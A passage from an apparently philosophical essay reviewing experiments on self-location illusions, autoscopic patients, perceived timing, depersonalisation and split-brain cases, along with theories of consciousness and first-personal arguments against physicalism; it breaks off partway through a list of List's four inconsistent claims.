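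Some reports come from people who were not seeking such a state. Coseru quotes Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who injured his head in a car accident. Sullivan recalled a "something" that had "no I as its subject and no content as its object", and hesitated even to call it awareness. He was not on a retreat, so training is a less likely explanation, though the injury may have made his memory less reliable. By contrast, Coseru also quotes a Transcendental Meditation practitioner who recognised in silent consciousness "the essence of my own self", but said a few sentences later that there was no longer any "I". A defender of the reference claim could cite the practitioner's first remark, and a critic could cite the second.

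To improve the evidence, Sebastián proposes that researchers explain to participants what a minimal first-person perspective is, then check that they can recognise it in ordinary absorbing experiences, such as watching a good film. Only then would researchers ask whether it was missing during meditation or under a drug. Since this perspective is either present or absent, participants who understood the question and felt confident should answer at one end of the scale or the other. The studies would also need meditators who are not Buddhists and drug users who have not absorbed Western ideas about ego dissolution. The same participants could answer separate questions about place and time, which a single score for ego dissolution leaves out.

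## Experiments and patients in which self, place and time come apart

People who lose their sense of self, place or time in meditation usually lose more than one of these at once and describe the experience afterwards. Experimenters can change one and see whether the others change too. If "I", "here" and "now" all refer to one awareness, we might expect them to vary together. Most of this research concerns "here", or what psychologists call self-location, which is where a person feels or believes she is.

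### Illusions that move "here"

In *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences* (Ehrsson, 2007), participants sat wearing a headset that showed live video from two cameras two metres behind them. They saw their own backs, as if they were sitting behind themselves. The experimenter touched each participant's chest, which the participant couldn't see, with a plastic rod. At the same time, he moved a second rod towards a spot just below the cameras, where the participant's chest would be if they were sitting there.

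After two minutes of this, 18 participants rated ten statements from −3 to +3. They agreed with the three that described the illusion and rejected the seven control statements. Some had already remarked on the illusion, and one said, "I was sitting over there, behind myself." Participants rated the statement that they were located behind the image of themselves +2.1 on average when the two rods moved together and +0.5 when the rods alternated.

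Ehrsson then swung a hammer at the spot below the cameras and measured skin conductance, which rises with fear, in 12 new participants. It rose more after the rods had moved together. To test whether participants had simply learned to expect a touch whenever something approached the cameras, Ehrsson touched 11 others on the shoulder so that they saw and felt the touch at the same time, but on their real body. The hammer frightened them less after this than after the illusion. The groups were small, and Ehrsson used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction.

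In the same year, *Video ergo sum* (Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues, 2007) reported a different shift. The experimenter stroked a participant's back while she watched a video image of it in front of her. Participants felt as if the body in the image was theirs, and judged themselves to be closer to it than they were. *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness* (2009) describes the method as a full-body version of the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own.

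In both experiments, people saw their own backs from about two metres behind. Ehrsson's participants felt they were at the cameras, while those of Lenggenhager and colleagues shifted forwards, towards the body they saw. So where people feel they are depends on touch as well as visual viewpoint.

Later studies make the forward shift look less reliable. In *Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies*, participants saw two virtual bodies in front of them and misjudged their own position towards the bodies by an average of 9.9 centimetres when sight and touch matched, and 10.8 centimetres when they did not. Their estimates also shifted towards ordinary objects, and none of the differences was significant. The shift may therefore come partly from looking at something in front of them.

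Pomés and Slater (2013), in *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body*, examined the objection that people merely recognise a distant virtual body as an image of themselves, without feeling that it is theirs. Thirty participants saw a virtual body 1.2 metres ahead that copied their upper-body movements. The 15 who received matching touches were more likely to feel them on the virtual body, but did not report a stronger sense of owning it. Maselli and Slater (2014), in *Sliding perspectives*, say it is debated how far a change in felt location also changes the sense of ownership.

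These experiments show that "here" can change while "I" does not. Ehrsson's participant placed himself behind his body but still said "I". Petkova and Ehrsson (2008), in *If I Were You*, report that people could even feel they were inside another person's body while shaking hands with their own. None of these experimenters systematically asked whether participants' sense of the present had changed, so the results separate place from self more clearly than they separate either from time.

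### Having a body in one place and seeing from another

In the sentence "I was sitting over there, behind myself", "I" refers to whoever is looking and "myself" refers to the body in the chair. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of 1PP-Location Contributes to Shaping the Perceived Self-location*, argue that a person's sense of where they are normally combines where their body seems to be with where they seem to be seeing from.

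Four experiments with 86 people used a headset and a camera placed behind the participant. In one condition, the participant walked forward about two metres while the camera stayed still, so that she saw her body leave her viewpoint. In another, she stood still while the experimenter pulled the camera away. Participants' sense of where their body was could separate from their sense of where they were seeing from, in either direction. If "here" normally depends on both, it does not straightforwardly refer to one thing, even before we compare it with "I" and "now".

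Experimenters have also tried to make people feel that they are in two places at once. In *Duplication of the bodily self*, Guterstam, Larsson and colleagues (2020) showed 20 participants a film of two identical bodies lying side by side, viewed as if the participants were looking down at their own body. When the touches participants felt matched those they saw on both bodies, they tended to agree that they had two bodies, with an average rating of 1.4 on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was −1.6 when the touches didn't match.

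Having two bodies was easier to induce than being in two places. In a further experiment, 30 participants saw one body in the testing room and the other in the corridor outside. They then rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they felt they were in each of three places:

| Place | Matching touches | Mismatched touches |
|---|---|---|
| the body in the testing room | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| the body in the corridor | 5.6 | 4.8 |
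| the participant's real position | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Only the first difference was even borderline significant. In a last, exploratory experiment, Guterstam and colleagues made the view jump every 20 seconds between two bodies on different beds, sometimes with a view from the ceiling as well. With matching touches, participants gave the statement that they were in two places at the same time average ratings between 0.6 and 0.8, just above the neutral point. Because the view jumped, some participants may have felt they were in one place while remembering the other.

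In *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information* (2025), Liang, Lin and colleagues used balance instead of touch. Participants wobbled on a half-ball while two avatars in a virtual gym wobbled in the same way. They felt that both avatars were their own and that their body was in both places. But when the experimenters used a row of numbered balls to measure where participants felt they themselves were, most located themselves at their viewpoint, between the avatars or behind them. Each of the main experiments had 40 participants. In the comparison condition, people stood on the floor and could not control the avatars, so it differed from the illusion condition in more than timing.

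Someone who believes in a single awareness could cite this result, because participants still felt that "I" was in one place when their body seemed to be in two. But this single "I" had a position in the virtual gym, and it moved when the experimenters moved the viewpoint. The awareness Deikman describes has no spatial dimensions, so it cannot have a position or move.

### Where in the body people locate themselves

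*Where am I in virtual reality?* distinguishes three questions that researchers have asked under the name "self-location" and whose answers may differ: where in the body a person seems to perceive the world from, where she feels she is in the surrounding space, and which part of her body she most identifies with.

When asked where in the body the self is located, most people choose the head or upper torso. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which children and adults placed the self close to the eyes, and another in which both sighted and blind people put the "I-that-perceives" near the middle of the head. *Self and Body Part Localization in Virtual Reality* reports that one group of researchers found that most individuals believe the self has a single location, while another found that some participants denied this. The second group also found that people put the self and mind in the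 head but the soul in the chest.

These people are probably not reporting where they find their awareness. *The (Gami)fictional Ego-Center* describes a task in which participants judged when a cartoon fly was in front of a cartoon girl's self. They again chose the head or upper torso, and they did the same for cartoon aliens. They could not have located an alien's self by introspection, so they must have used some general idea of where selves are. They may have used the same idea when they answered about themselves.

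### Patients who are in two places

Some patients spontaneously report the kind of experience that Guterstam and colleagues struggled to induce. In *The Double Within*, Reis, Cardoso and colleagues (2025) distinguish three conditions in which people see a double of themselves. In autoscopy, the person sees the double but does not feel connected to it. In an out-of-body experience, she seems to have left her body and to be looking at it from outside. In heautoscopy, the boundary between her and the double is blurred.

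*The bilocated mind* quotes a patient with heautoscopy who seemed to be standing at the foot of her bed looking down at herself, while also seeing from her physical position. Asked where she was, she answered, "I am at both positions at the same time." *Autoscopic phenomena* reports that such patients can feel a "double consciousness" and often seem to share thoughts with the double.

The three conditions may have different causes in the brain. *Autoscopic Hallucinations in an African American Female Patient With Schizophrenia* cites studies linking heautoscopy to damage in the left posterior insula, autoscopic hallucinations to the right occipital cortex, and out-of-body experiences to the temporoparietal cortex. But these cases are rare, and many of the patients have epilepsy or schizophrenia. Some patients also alternate rapidly between the two positions, which is hard to distinguish from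 being in both at once.

If the patient by the bed described her experience accurately, she had one "I" but two places she could call "here". Anyone who thinks both words refer to the same awareness has to explain this difference. They could say that a single awareness contained two apparent locations. This is coherent, but it makes the locations part of what she was aware of, so it gives no reason to think that "here" referred to the awareness itself.

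### Immersive video

A person wearing a headset can feel present at a filmed concert even though she cannot walk around in it or see a body of her own. For *Enhancing Presence, Deepening Fan Intensity* (2026), Toida, Hiranuma and colleagues filmed the same song by a Japanese idol group from 1.2 metres and from 7.6 metres. Twenty-four people watched both films, and half of them saw the closer one first.

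After the closer film, participants reported a stronger sense of having been there and scored higher on self-location. A third measure, which included whether the video became the dominant reality, did not differ significantly between the films (p = 0.059). The biggest difference was in whether people felt they could act, for instance by reaching out to touch a performer. They also felt psychologically closer to the group afterwards.

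The experiment is weak evidence about "here". Its two self-location questions asked whether participants felt in the midst of the events and part of the experience, and a person could say yes because she was absorbed. The closer film also gave a better view of the performers' faces. The researchers work for two companies and recruited participants through the group's social media accounts, and half of the participants belonged to its fan club. Nobody measured whether "I" or "now" changed along with "here".

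In *Bodyless Presence*, Koichi Toida (2026) makes the philosophical argument that in immersive video the sense of being somewhere remains while the sense of owning a body and acting on the surroundings weakens. The viewer can still turn her head to look around, and her real body is sitting on a chair, so this is not a self without a body. When the camera shakes, she may feel that her own position has become unstable.

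Toida (2026), in *Present After Presence*, extends the argument to time. A viewer may know that a concert took place last year and still experience it as unfolding now. Toida concludes that "here" and "now" are resilient, meaning that they survive when some of their usual supports are weakened, but does not conclude that they are necessary. Toida also concedes that the argument has less direct experimental support for "now" than for "here", and proposes comparing live and recorded video with the same content.

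Toida argues that taking away for-me-ness would leave no experience to study, because every change an experimenter makes to a participant's experience is still a change in somebody's experience. Toida doesn't claim that an experiment has isolated for-me-ness. A critic can accept that every experience belongs to somebody but deny that this is part of what the experience is like, as Howell and Thompson do. The concert films can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the viewers to have experiences.

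### Later events and the present

What a person experiences as happening at the moment of a flash can depend on what happens next. David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski showed this in *Motion Integration and Postdiction in Visual Awareness* (2000). Participants watched a disc flash inside a ring that was moving along a circular path. If the ring kept moving, the flash seemed to trail behind it, although the two were aligned. If the ring stopped at the moment of the flash, they seemed aligned. If the ring reversed, the flash seemed displaced the other way. The ring's motion before the flash was the same each time, so the difference had to come from what followed, mostly within about 80 milliseconds.

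There are two ways to explain this. The brain might wait briefly before producing any experience of the flash, or it might produce one experience at once and then replace the memory of it. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that nothing could distinguish these explanations, since the participant would give the same report either way. They also argued that at such short intervals there is no fact about which is right.

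If this account is correct, there may be no exact moment at which a flash enters awareness. That is hard to reconcile with the picture of awareness as a place where contents arrive one after another. A lasting awareness might still have contents whose timing is slightly indefinite, so the constancy claim is not refuted. But "now" in "the flash is happening now" would depend on how the brain arranges events, and the supposed background awareness would not help explain it.

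Toida describes intentional binding, in which a person's own action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are. Researchers have used this as an indirect measure of the sense of having caused something, which would connect "now" with "I". However, the binding also varies with a person's beliefs about cause and effect, so it does not measure the sense of self alone.

### The man who hears voices before lips move

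PH, a retired pilot aged 67, began to hear people speak before he saw their lips move. He first noticed this while watching television and thought the dubbing was bad, but then it happened in conversation. Freeman, Ipser and colleagues (2013), in *Sight and sound out of synch*, found two small lesions in his brain. They tested him with films of a speaking face, shifting the sound earlier or later by up to half a second.

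In one task, PH judged whether the voice or the lip movement came first. The two seemed simultaneous to him when the voice came 210 milliseconds late. The other task used the McGurk effect, an illusion in which the lips change the syllable a listener hears, so that a voice saying "ba" combined with lips mouthing "ga" often sounds like "da". If PH simply heard events before he saw them, the illusion should also have been strongest when the voice came late, but it was strongest when the voice came 240 milliseconds early.

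Freeman and colleagues suggest that different processes in the brain keep different times, and that each person perceives the timing of an event relative to the average of those times. In a room full of clocks, one slow clock pulls the average back, so the accurate clocks seem fast. Similarly, if PH's lesions delayed sound in the process that combines voices with lip movements, sound would seem early in the process that judges order. His two results nearly cancel out, averaging (210 − 240) / 2 = −15 milliseconds.

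Among 37 healthy participants, those who needed a voice to come later for it to seem simultaneous tended to need it earlier for the strongest illusion (a correlation of −0.47). A similar pattern appeared in 24 people who watched two balls that seemed either to bounce off or pass through each other. But *Sight and sound persistently out of synch* reports that the negative correlation did not recur when the researchers later used very different stimuli for the two tasks.

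PH is also less unusual than his complaint suggests. His judgements of order were not statistically abnormal compared with those of healthy people his age, although his McGurk result was abnormal. Ten of the 37 healthy participants reliably judged simultaneous voices and lips to be out of order. His problem was also confined to speech, since he judged finger clicks and flashes paired with noise more or less normally.

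PH apparently knew who and where he was while he perceived speech and lip movements out of order, which is some evidence that timing can go wrong independently of the sense of self and place. It is not evidence that he had two "nows", because only the first task measured when events seemed to happen. The second measured how much lip movements affected what he heard, and they could do so without his feeling a second "now". The case is stronger evidence against a single clock in the brain than against a single awareness.

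### Thoughts and experiences that do not feel like one's own

The patient whose inserted thoughts seemed to come from Eamonn Andrews had lost the sense of producing them, but she kept enough of a sense of herself to complain that they were coming into *her* mind. She presumably did not think that she was where Andrews was.

In thought insertion, a person believes that some of the thoughts in their mind belong to someone else. Researchers have imitated part of this experience in healthy people. In *Simulated Thought Insertion* (2016), Jay Olson and colleagues asked participants to choose numbers inside a fake brain scanner. They told participants that the machine could either read their choices or influence them, and used a magician's trick to make it appear to work. Participants reported feeling less control over their choices when they believed the machine was influencing them. That feeling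 is much milder than thought insertion, and participants may have been saying what they thought the experimenters expected.

People with depersonalisation disorder feel like outside observers of themselves, and the world often seems unreal to them too. If a single sense of awareness had weakened, we might expect all their symptoms to strengthen or weaken together. In *Unpacking the Depersonalization Syndrome* (2005), Mauricio Sierra and colleagues analysed a symptom questionnaire from 138 patients and found four groups of symptoms: strange experiences of the body, emotional numbness, disturbed recall and alienation from the surroundings. A patient can therefore score higher for estrangement from her body than for estrangement from her surroundings.

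Like the meditators' questionnaire, this shows which answers vary together, but it would not reveal an awareness common to all the patients. People with depersonalisation also usually describe things *as if* they were unreal or not their own, while knowing that this is not so. When such a patient says "I feel as if I am not here", she and her listener both know whom and what place she means, so her words still refer as usual, even though what they normally express has changed.

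### Split-brain patients

In all the cases so far, a single awareness could have received everything, but split-brain patients raise the possibility that awareness itself has divided. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres. When a patient who has had this surgery looks at a central point, each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of that point.

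Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, discusses experiments in which Justine Sergent showed a numeral to each hemisphere at the same time. Patients answered by pushing a lever with either hand. When asked whether the two numbers were the same or different, they did no better than chance, as one would expect if neither hemisphere had information about what was shown to the other. But they found it easy to indicate which number was higher, and were highly accurate. In a third experiment, they could also indicate that two numbers were equal, less accurately but well above chance. An hour later, they again failed when asked whether two numbers were the same.

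A patient who knows that 7 is higher than 6 has enough information to know that they are different. Sergent proposed that the hemispheres share information about quantity but not about the identity of the numerals. Hurley points out that this raises the question of whether the patients could have a partly unified consciousness, rather than one fully unified consciousness or two separate ones. Suppose a patient's experience of a quantity is unified with what she sees on the left and with what she sees on the right, but those two are not unified with each other. We could not then sort her experiences into one awareness or two. Hurley notes that Thomas Nagel found this inconsistent with how we ordinarily think of the unity of consciousness.

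Sergent made no such claim about consciousness. Some of the information may have been unconscious, or there may have been two centres of consciousness with some of the same contents. Colwyn Trevarthen, whose results Hurley also describes, argued that surgery cannot completely duplicate consciousness, because both hemispheres remain connected to the brain stem. In one of his tests, a patient looked at a central point while trying to respond with the left hand to an object on the right. The object seemed to vanish as soon as the hand began to move. So activity in one hemisphere could apparently affect what the patient saw through the other.

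Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients for *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017). The patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and roughly where, by speaking or with either hand. On the older view, they should have been able to report objects on the left only with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. Yet they could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients' perception was divided but that each patient was still one conscious agent.

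Lukas Volz, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues replied in 2018 that two separate hemispheres could give the same results because each has some control over both sides of the body and because they can cue each other, for instance through small movements that both can detect. Such cues could carry a simple answer like "something appeared on the left" but not enough detail for a comparison. Tyler Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full Interhemispheric Integration Sustained by a Fraction of Posterior Callosal Fibers*, found that a small remnant of the corpus callosum can keep the two hemispheres working together. Conclusions about divided awareness therefore depend on knowing exactly what the surgeons cut. The studies with the most detailed tests also have very few patients.

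Even if a split-brain patient has two awarenesses, "I", "here" and "now" may not separate from one another. Each awareness could have its own "I", "here" and "now", and if the unity claim is true, all three would refer to that awareness. But the patient usually speaks through the left hemisphere, so when she says "I am hungry", her "I" would refer to only one of the two awarenesses, while her doctors would take it to mean the whole patient.

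### Whether one awareness receives it all

A defender of the unity claim can give the same answer to every case except, perhaps, the last. On this view, the participant behind the cameras, the patient by the bed and PH each had a single awareness with unusual contents. The experiments could not have ruled this out, because the defender would have said the same if self, place and time had always changed together.

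To make the reply testable, its defender needs to explain what difference it makes to receive contents in one awareness. Plausibly, a person who is aware of two things together can compare them. The patients tested by Pinto and colleagues are then a problem, since they could report objects on both sides of the visual field but not compare them. The defender might respond that comparing two things requires more than being aware of both. That could be right, but it means giving up the most obvious sign of a single awareness.

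Hurley suggests a more demanding test. Sergent's patients would see the same pair of numerals and press a button for the higher number, or a middle button if the numbers are equal, while saying aloud whether the numbers are the same or different. If a patient repeatedly pressed the button for "equal" while saying "different", and did not notice the conflict, it would be hard to maintain that one awareness contained both judgements. The conflict would not be conclusive, however, since the information behind one answer might be unconscious. The test would need some independent sign that both judgements were conscious, such as the patient's confidence in each. If her answers agreed, she might have had one awareness all along, or the task might have made her two sources of information cooperate.

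Asking Ingrid whether she feels like one person would not settle whether she has a single awareness. Hurley argues that we cannot make sense of the unity of consciousness from its contents alone. If one patient had two awarenesses, each might contain the thought "there is only one of me here", and both thoughts would be false. Ingrid's feeling of being a single awareness is likewise part of what she experiences, so it may be accurate but cannot show on its own that she has only one awareness.

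The defender could instead say that one person's experiences belong to one awareness by definition, even if she cannot compare them. No result would then count against the reply, but it would no longer be a discovery about patients or anyone else, and it would not support the claim that "I", "here" and "now" refer to that awareness. When one of Ehrsson's participants says "I am sitting behind my body", he is mistaken, because he is in the chair, two metres in front of the cameras. The thinker in Anscombe's tank who calls it quiet while an alarm rings is mistaken in the same way.

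## Theories that put first-personal awareness at the core of consciousness

Ehrsson's participant was wrong about where he was, but he was still having an experience. Theories of consciousness try to explain what makes a state like his conscious, when much of what happens in the brain involves no experience. Some of them make awareness of oneself or of one's own experience central. If one of these theories succeeded, it would support the core claim better than introspection can.

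Even before they start building theories, researchers tend to disagree about whether first-personal awareness is essential to consciousness. Williford reports in *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance* that a significant share of them regard "subjective character", another name for for-me-ness, as essential. He reports that another significant share think qualities such as colours and pains come first, and that a sense of self is a later product of thought or social life. Among neuroscientists, Antonio Damasio treats a sense of self as essential, but Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch have doubted this, partly because people can become so absorbed in something that they seem to lose all sense of themselves.

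Those who doubt these theories can add that bees and worms may be conscious, though they hardly seem to have a sense of self. Defenders reply that people absorbed in a task keep a faint awareness of themselves, and that this awareness is simple enough for a bee to have. Williford does not expect appeals to intuition to settle the dispute, and suggests that each side model what it considers essential to consciousness until researchers can test the models against each other.

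### First-order and higher-order theories

First-order theories start from what particular experiences represent. In the versions Fred Dretske and Michael Tye defend, Ingrid Solberg's experience of a red tram is conscious because it represents the tram and its colour in the right way. Unconscious states can also represent red, so these theories need a further condition, such as that the information feeds directly into her reasoning and decisions. The explanation doesn't involve Ingrid's awareness of herself. Supporters often appeal to the transparency of experience.

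Williford objects that whatever appears must appear to someone, and that first-order theories seem to allow pains that appear to no one. A first-order theorist could answer that Ingrid's pain appears to her because it is her brain that represents the injury. Even if her pain must appear to her, it doesn't follow that she also appears to herself, and Williford accepts that this further claim would need a separate argument.

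Higher-order theories try to include self-awareness in their account of consciousness. According to David Rosenthal, Ingrid's perception of the tram is conscious because she also has a thought that she is seeing a tram. If that thought had to be conscious too, she would need another thought about it, and so on without end. Rosenthal stops the regress by allowing the higher-order thought to be unconscious.

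Williford describes two difficulties with this. First, if Ingrid's perception represents a green ball while her thought represents her as seeing a red one, it is unclear which colour she would experience. Second, she might have the thought without any perception for it to be about. If she would still seem to see a ball, the thought alone produces the experience, and the theory has to explain why an unconscious thought should do that.

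### Conscious states that are aware of themselves

Self-representational theories, such as Uriah Kriegel's, combine the perception and the thought about it in a single state. Ingrid's conscious state represents both the tram and itself. No further state is needed, so the regress never starts. The second difficulty does not arise either, because a state cannot represent itself without existing. Deikman avoided a similar regress by saying that we know the observer by being it, and self-representation is one suggestion about how that could work.

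The difficulty about red and green remains, because a state might represent itself incorrectly. Kidd argues that self-representational theories need a kind of infallibility about how a state represents itself, and that a naturalistic theory can allow for this only if the state has a suitable structure and refers to itself directly, as an indexical does. This gives indexicals a role in a theory of consciousness, but they refer to a mental state rather than a lasting awareness.

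Williford prefers self-representational theories to the other two kinds but doubts that representing itself could make a state conscious. In an example from Millikan, a beaver slaps its tail on the water as a signal, and the splash can represent the time at which it occurs. The splash works rather like a token of "now", but nobody thinks it is conscious. So even if all conscious states represent themselves, we still need to explain why they are conscious and the splash is not.

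Many naturalistic theories also make the content of a mental state depend on its history. Suppose lightning in a swamp happened to assemble an exact physical duplicate of Ingrid. The duplicate's brain would have no history, so on these theories its states would have no content, and if consciousness depends on content, the duplicate would not be conscious. Williford finds it absurd that how the duplicate's atoms came together could determine whether she feels anything. A theory could avoid this by making content depend only on the duplicate's present state, but Williford thinks such theories have equally serious problems.

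Williford therefore replaces self-representation with self-acquaintance. Ingrid's experience can represent a pink rat that does not exist, but she can be acquainted only with what is real. If she were aware of her own consciousness only by representing it, it too might not exist. Williford thinks it makes no sense to say that things only appear to appear to us, and concludes that every episode of consciousness is directly acquainted with itself. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish will not be persuaded, because they think phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist.

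On this theory, the subject of an experience is the episode of consciousness itself. Colours, sounds and thoughts are something like its parts, and the episode is the whole to which they appear. This would explain why Hume found no self among his perceptions, since he was looking for another part rather than the whole.

Williford's theory makes self-awareness essential to consciousness but, unlike the core claim, does not make contents secondary. Contents are like parts of an episode of consciousness, and Williford doubts that there are episodes without parts, except perhaps in very special circumstances. The theory also gives little support to constancy, because it does not require one episode to last from one day to the next. Self-awareness also carries no personal mark that would show whether two experiences belonged to the same person.

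Williford says that "I" normally refers to a whole history of connected experiences "and much else besides", but that its use is anchored in present experience. Someone with no lasting memory could still think "I am seeing this" from one moment to the next. Williford's point about anchoring concerns what makes the thought possible. The ordinary "I" still refers to much more than the present episode, which counts against a defender of the reference claim who says that "I" refers to that episode in its basic use.

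The theory also describes consciousness more than it explains it. Williford leaves "appearing" undefined and relies on readers to recognise it in themselves. He thinks self-acquaintance could be a complex physical structure that people know only incompletely from the inside. But until someone specifies that structure, we can't use the theory to determine which brains are conscious.

### Self-location

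A scientific theory of what the brain has to do could fill this gap. Peters, in *Consciousness as Recursive, Spatiotemporal Self-Location*, comes closest to building one out of "I", "here" and "now". Peters starts from the fact that an animal must keep its internal conditions within certain limits to survive, which it does partly by moving around. To control these movements as they happen, the brain must keep track of where the animal is. It does this partly by path integration, which means working out the animal's position from its own movements instead of from landmarks. It also keeps track of the animal's speed and how long it has been travelling.

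Peters argues that the brain extracts a permanent outline, "this-here-now", from these calculations. In human beings, "this" becomes "I". Evolution favoured circuits that save energy by predicting the results of an action instead of waiting for them. According to Peters, the most developed of these circuits process the outline in a continuous loop, even when there is no movement to control. Peters identifies this recursive processing with the feeling of being oneself here and now.

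The outline is the same at every waking moment, so this theory also includes something constant. But its three parts represent different things. "This" represents the moving agent, "here" its actual location and "now" the actual time. Peters also calls these parts the basic *content* of consciousness, so a defender of the core claim, who distinguishes awareness from all its contents, cannot identify awareness with the outline.

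Peters notes that nearly all animals, including crustaceans, track their own position. Since this tracking can presumably occur without consciousness, the loop has to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious tracking. But it isn't obvious why a loop should feel like anything. A phone in a road tunnel can also run a loop, using its speed and its last estimate of its position to make the next one. Peters could answer that a phone has no internal conditions to keep within limits. If that is the important difference, however, the animal's biological needs explain much of why it is conscious, and "this-here-now" explains less than it seemed to.

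### Damasio's core consciousness and Searle's field

In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Damasio describes "core consciousness", which gives an organism a sense of self about one moment, now, and one place, here. It arises when the brain represents how an object is changing the state of the body. When Ingrid notices the tram, for example, her brain represents both the tram and how her body is responding to it. "Extended consciousness" adds her remembered past and expected future.

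Damasio supports the distinction between core and extended consciousness with evidence from patients. During some epileptic seizures, people stay awake and may drink from a cup or walk about, but seem to have no sense of self and remember nothing afterwards. He takes them to have lost both kinds of consciousness. People with transient global amnesia temporarily lose much of their extended consciousness but keep core consciousness. However, the seizures do not show that experience requires a sense of self. A person who remembers nothing may still have had experiences during the seizure without a sense of self, as first-order theorists think is possible.

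Damasio's theory also differs from the view that consciousness is a constant awareness. The brain generates core consciousness in pulses, one for each object, so contents come first. The self in this theory is the living organism as the brain represents it. Peters rejects even this self-model, arguing that "this-here-now" represents a changing relation between an agent and its surroundings.

John Searle comes closer to the core claim in *Consciousness* (2000), which contrasts two ways of studying the brain. On the "building-block" approach, consciousness consists of separate experiences, such as seeing red or tasting beer, and researchers hope to understand it by finding out how the brain produces one of them. Searle prefers the "unified-field" approach, on which new experiences change a conscious field that already exists. If Ingrid wakes in a dark, silent room, she is already conscious,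 though she sees and hears almost nothing. When she switches on the lamp, the light changes her conscious field instead of adding a separate piece of consciousness.

But Ingrid's field is not empty in the dark, because she can feel the bed and the blankets. Searle's example shows that she can be conscious without seeing or hearing, but not that she can be conscious without any contents. The field he describes is also a brain state that can end when she falls into dreamless sleep. He gives no reason to think that "I", "here" and "now" refer to it.

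### What the theories predict

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First-order theories | It represents the world in a form the person can use | Experiences can occur without any self-awareness |
| Williford's theory | It is acquainted with itself | Even a completely absorbed person has some self-awareness |
| Peters's theory | It depends on a loop that locates the agent in space and time | If the loop stops, experience stops, even if the senses still respond |
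| Damasio's theory | The brain represents how an object affects the body | People can lose extended consciousness and keep core consciousness, but not the reverse |
| Searle's theory | It belongs to a field that is already conscious | Activating colour areas in an otherwise unconscious brain will not produce an experience of red |

Searle's prediction is the clearest of these. Sensory areas of the brain can still respond under anaesthesia when patients report no experience, which fits his theory. But this finding also fits a first-order theory on which information has to reach reasoning and decision-making before it becomes conscious. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to find out whether a person could experience red and nothing else, but such a person would be unable to report the experience.

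Peters's theory is consistent with patients seeming to be in two places at once, because their brains are still assigning them locations. Meditators who report no sense of self, place or time are harder for the theory to explain. If participant 3268 was conscious with no sense of space or time, either the loop had stopped without ending consciousness, or it was running without producing a feeling of being here now. Peters could reply that the participant misremembered the experience.

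Williford's theory gives self-awareness the most basic role, but its prediction is the hardest to test because a defender can always say that the self-awareness was too faint to notice. None of these theories has yet predicted a result that only a constant, undivided awareness could explain.

### Hellie's question

Suppose one of these theories is correct and explains every detail of Ingrid's experience in Oslo and Tomás Vega's in Ushuaia. Benj Hellie argued in *Against Egalitarianism* (2013) that even such a complete theory would leave out something about consciousness. Hellie asks why, of all the subjects in the world, "the Hellie-subject" is the one whose pains are "live". This is known as the vertiginous question.

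In Hellie's example, the Hellie-subject is acquainted with a pain in the right arm, and the Chalmers-subject with a pain in the left arm. Hellie feels only the pain in the right arm. We can't explain this just by listing which subject is acquainted with which pain. Both subjects appear on the list in the same way, so it doesn't explain why Hellie feels one subject's pains and not the other's.

An obvious reply is that Hellie feels the Hellie-subject's pains because Hellie *is* that subject. Chalmers could give the same kind of answer. Hellie thinks this leaves the question open, since it establishes only that each subject's experiences are live for that subject. Someone can also regard it as a brute fact that he is one person and not another. The fact would then have no explanation, but a complete account of the world would still have to include it.

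A first-personal fact is a supposed fact that holds only from one subject's point of view and that no impersonal description contains. Thomas Nagel gave an early argument for such facts in *Physicalism* (1965). He imagined a complete description of the world without words like "I". It would cover everyone's body, history and thoughts, including Thomas Nagel's. Nagel thought it would still leave out the fact that he *was* Thomas Nagel.

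### List's argument against physicalism

List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, turns this idea into a formal argument. One set of facts "supervenes" on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does too. In an example from Lewis, a printer makes a picture of a triangle out of dots. The triangle supervenes on the dots, because nobody could change the shape without changing any dots. List takes physicalism to be the view that all facts supervene on physical facts in this way, and argues:

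1. Some facts about experience are first-personal.
2. Physical facts, as people usually understand them, are third-personal, meaning that they are the same from every point of view.
3. First-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal facts.
4. So some facts about experience do not supervene on physical facts, and physicalism is false.

List supports the third premise with Lewis's example of two gods. All the third-personal facts are the same whichever god's point of view we consider, but "I am the one on the tallest mountain" is true from only one god's point of view. Unlike other well-known arguments against physicalism, this one does not rely on imagining a zombie, or on what a scientist who had never seen red would learn on seeing it.

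List's argument would also refute ordinary dualism, the view that people have non-physical properties or souls. A complete description of all the souls in the world would still leave out which one is mine. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that "I" refers to a Cartesian ego.

Most critics will reject the first premise. On Kaplan's theory, Ingrid's "I am cold" and Tomás's "She is cold", said of Ingrid, express the same proposition. They represent one fact in different ways, so there is no additional first-personal fact. List replies by quoting Chalmers's remark that "it is the world as I find it that needs explanation". But explaining the world as Ingrid finds it may only require explaining why she represents it from where she is. Similarly, we can explain the perspective of a photograph of the tram stop by where it was taken, without positing an extra perspectival fact about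 the tram stop.

One can take indexical thoughts seriously without accepting List's conclusion, as Perry does. His examples of the shopper and the hiker helped make these thoughts famous, but he defends physicalism in *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*. Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, disputes Perry's replies to the main arguments against physicalism, including the zombie argument.

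### Four claims that cannot all be true

Even people who accept first-personal facts have to explain how the facts of different subjects fit together. List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that the following four claims are inconsistent, although each is plausible and any three are consistent:

- First-person realism: every conscious subject has first-personal facts.
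- Non-solipsism: at least two conscious subjects really exist.
- Non-fragmentation: all the facts in any one world can hold together.
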